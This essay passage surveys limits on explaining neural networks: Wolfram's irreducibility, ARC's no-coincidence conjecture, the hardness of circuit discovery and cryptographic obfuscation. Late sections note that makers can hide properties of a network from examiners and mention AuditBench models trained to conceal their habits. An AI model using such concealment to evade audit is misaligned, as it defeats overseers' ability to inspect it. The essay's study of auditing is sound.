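The best-known argument that some systems have no short explanation comes from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Astronomers can work out the date of a future eclipse without simulating every day until then. Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) argues that such a shortcut must be more sophisticated than the system it predicts. But some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, and no calculation is more sophisticated than theirs. In general, the only way to find out what these systems will do is to follow every step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility and suspects that it is common in nature.

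His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A run of 99 ones therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, so after 40 steps it is 99 − 2 × 40 = 19 cells long. Rule 110 is just as easy to write down, but it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no such formula covers everything it does.

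Irreducibility limits prediction more than it limits description. Eight bits describe rule 110 completely, but there is no quick way to work out its consequences. The digit network, by contrast, has a long and baffling description, but it needs only about 26,000 multiplications to classify an image, so nobody needs a shortcut to its answers. Irreducibility may matter more for language models that write long chains of reasoning, because each step depends on the ones before it.

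An irreducible system can also have features that are easy to predict. Wolfram grants at the end of the 1985 paper that simpler computations could still answer some questions. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such questions by grouping cells and ignoring some of the detail. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it differs from rule 128 only in that a 0 with exactly one neighbour equal to 1 also becomes 1. They divided the cells into groups of three and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then follow rule 128 exactly, taking one step for every three steps of the original. This works because three adjacent ones can only come from five adjacent ones, so long runs of ones shrink steadily whatever the surrounding cells do.

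They found simplified descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these descriptions are themselves complex. Rule 110 is the only rule they describe as proven to be irreducible, and the predictable feature they found in it is trivial: the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row. Still, rule 146 shows that a system can look random in detail and obey a simple law at a larger scale.

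In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies irreducibility to trained networks. He used grids where each position follows one of two simple rules. A program changed one position at a time at random and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. The program found solutions easily, but Wolfram couldn't identify a mechanism in most of them. Yet a person could build a simple solution by using the second rule at a single well-chosen position. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall stands, but the only explanation of its pattern is which stones were available. He concludes that we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained network, although there will always be "pockets of computational reducibility".

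In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball warns that rules demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to work well over time. But he still expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable.

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that trial and error can produce a messy solution even when a simple one exists. They are weaker evidence that the messy solutions have no explanation, because he judged this largely from pictures of them and did not prove that any were irreducible. Thompson's tone circuit also looked absurd, but years later he and Layzell explained most of it.

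### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, holds nearly the opposite view. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume something explained it. A trained network predicts text far better than a random one, and ARC believes this must have an explanation too.

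The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes the idea precise using logic circuits, which are built from gates and are different from the circuits that researchers find inside networks. Each logic circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and is reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is a property called *P*, which a circuit has if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

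Let *N* = 2ⁿ. There are *N*² inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in *N* chance of also ending in *n* zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 1/*N*)^(*N*²) ≈ e^(−*N*).

For *n* = 10, this is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

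The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a checking program *V*, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice about it, and that

- for every circuit with property *P*, some advice makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice's length and *V*'s running time must both be polynomial in the circuit's size, meaning that neither may grow faster than some fixed power of that size.

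Testing the circuit on a sample of inputs would not be enough to check *P*. When *n* = 100, a random circuit has an enormous number of inputs that violate *P*, but finding one by trying inputs at random would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but dropped this version partly because a checker could just try a few inputs. With *P*, the advice has to describe something about the circuit's structure.

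The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has *P*. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It then has about a 37% chance of having *P*, so having *P* is no longer surprising. *V* has to accept every such circuit that does have *P*, so it will probably also accept some that don't. If *V* had to reject every circuit without *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

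Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to understand large networks. Advice of polynomial length could be longer than the circuit. ARC suspects that advice roughly as long as the circuit would be enough, but even that would not be a short, faithful summary. ARC also doesn't require people to be able to follow its explanations, because it wants computers to use them, for instance to detect when a model is behaving well for an unusual reason.

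The conjecture remains open, but later work has strengthened and extended it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC's Jacob Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if *P* turned out not to be rare among random circuits. That now seems unlikely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) states that *P* is rare, citing a recent proof that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

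Dunbar and Aaronson take a first step towards a version for neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost unrelated, so that a pattern in the outputs would be a coincidence. Networks that use ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, don't have this property. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function's output, so that it averages zero, makes the correlations of almost all pairs of inputs shrink towards zero instead. For these networks, the proposed coincidence is that no input in a chosen set makes all the outputs negative.

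Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They write that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the conjecture is about random circuits that happen to have a rare property, while training selects networks very differently. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, could never be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

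### Explanations that cost too much to find

If the conjecture is true, advice exists, but people may not be able to find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. For example, anyone can give a language model random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing the model's weights. ARC hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, in which case a computer could search for explanations by a process similar to training.

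*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits inside simple layered neural networks like the one that reads digits. Suppose someone wants the smallest set of that network's 64 inner units that gives the right answer for one image without the other units. There are 2⁶⁴ possible sets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

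A cleverer method could do much better on this particular network. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The table lists some of their results for questions about a network's behaviour on given inputs.

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
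|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that produces the output by itself | Hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that controls the output under activation patching | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit able to produce the output | Hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | Hard, but manageable if the chosen set is small |
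| A circuit that produces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | Easy |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs but not to another | Easy |

Here "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. The hard problems do not become easy when networks have only a few layers. Accepting a nearly minimal circuit does not help either, because no efficient method can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is even harder.

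The easy version of the circuit problem requires only a circuit with at least one unit it can't do without. We can look for one by removing the digit network's inner units one at a time. If removing a unit changes the output, the circuit that still included that unit is an answer. This takes at most 64 steps, but the circuit may still contain many useless units. Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC, which removes connections one by one, is suited to this easier problem. They think this helps explain why such methods find circuits that work on the examples tested but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

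These results describe the worst case. A method that works on every network must handle even networks built to encode a very difficult puzzle, and trained networks may be easier. Many of the problems in the table can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, but existing programs often solve it in practice. Researchers can also try to make networks easier to search, as OpenAI did by training models with very few connections.

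Adolfi and colleagues write that their findings "should not paralyze" interpretability, but also that the evidence so far suggests trained networks are not easy cases. They cite experiments in which circuit-finding methods gave conflicting or unfaithful results. This is fairly weak evidence, because the methods themselves may be poor. Understanding a mechanism also doesn't usually require finding the smallest circuit, since a person can follow a circuit that includes a few unnecessary neurons.

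The results about removing neurons are more worrying for safety. Testing neurons one at a time can't rule out that a small set of them controls a dangerous behaviour, because the network may have a second route to the same answer. Neurons would have to be tested together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

The makers of an ordinary network face the same difficulty as everyone else, because they have the same weights to search.

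### Programs that someone has scrambled

Makers have an advantage if they write a program they understand and then disguise it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) describes an obfuscator as a kind of compiler that produces a new program with the same behaviour as the original but "unreadable" in some sense. Ideally, the new program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anyone who had its code could learn no more from it than they could by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

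Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that having its code is no more useful than being able to run it. Their proof constructs programs that output a secret when given the code of any program that behaves the same way. Someone with the scrambled code can give the program its own code as input and read the secret, but someone who can only choose inputs has no such code to give it. Having the code of these programs is therefore always an advantage, however thoroughly it is scrambled. But the proof doesn't show that every program can be deciphered.

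Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient examiner can tell which of them a scrambled version came from (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*). Ragavan and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to compute *x*² − *y*². One program squares both numbers and subtracts, so for 7 and 3 it computes 49 − 9 = 40. The other multiplies their sum by their difference, 10 × 4 = 40. Normally, anyone could tell the programs apart by looking at their intermediate values. After obfuscation, the examiner can still see and change every intermediate value, but can't efficiently work out which method the programmer used.

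For years, proposed constructions relied on new assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. Cryptographers have since shown how to build this kind of obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but a quantum computer could break these versions. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) describes whether any version can resist quantum computers as an open question. Scrambling methods with no proof of security have a poor record. In a 2021 contest for such methods, participants broke all 97 entries before it ended.

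Under cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a neural network can hide a property of it from any efficient examiner, even one who has all the weights. Dunbar and Aaronson cite this possibility as one reason it is hard to develop a theory of what models do internally.

This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture. A hidden property can have a short explanation that anyone could check once they had it, but the maker may be the only person who has it. The maker's private knowledge matters most in such cases, because neither a better theory of networks nor any realistic amount of computing would replace it.

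But these guarantees hold only if someone deliberately chooses a secret and uses it in a carefully designed procedure to hide something. Ordinary training gives us no reason to assume that anyone has done this. The results of training can be confusing, but they usually confuse the makers too, as OpenAI's goblins did. Even the makers of the AuditBench models, who deliberately trained them to conceal their habits, did not use cryptography.

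Where a model came from therefore affects how an examiner can interpret its unexplained parts. A company that trained the model itself and controlled the process has good reason to treat such a part as not yet understood rather than deliberately hidden. Someone who downloads weights from an untrusted source can't rule out deliberate hiding from the weights alone, and may need evidence about who made the model and how.
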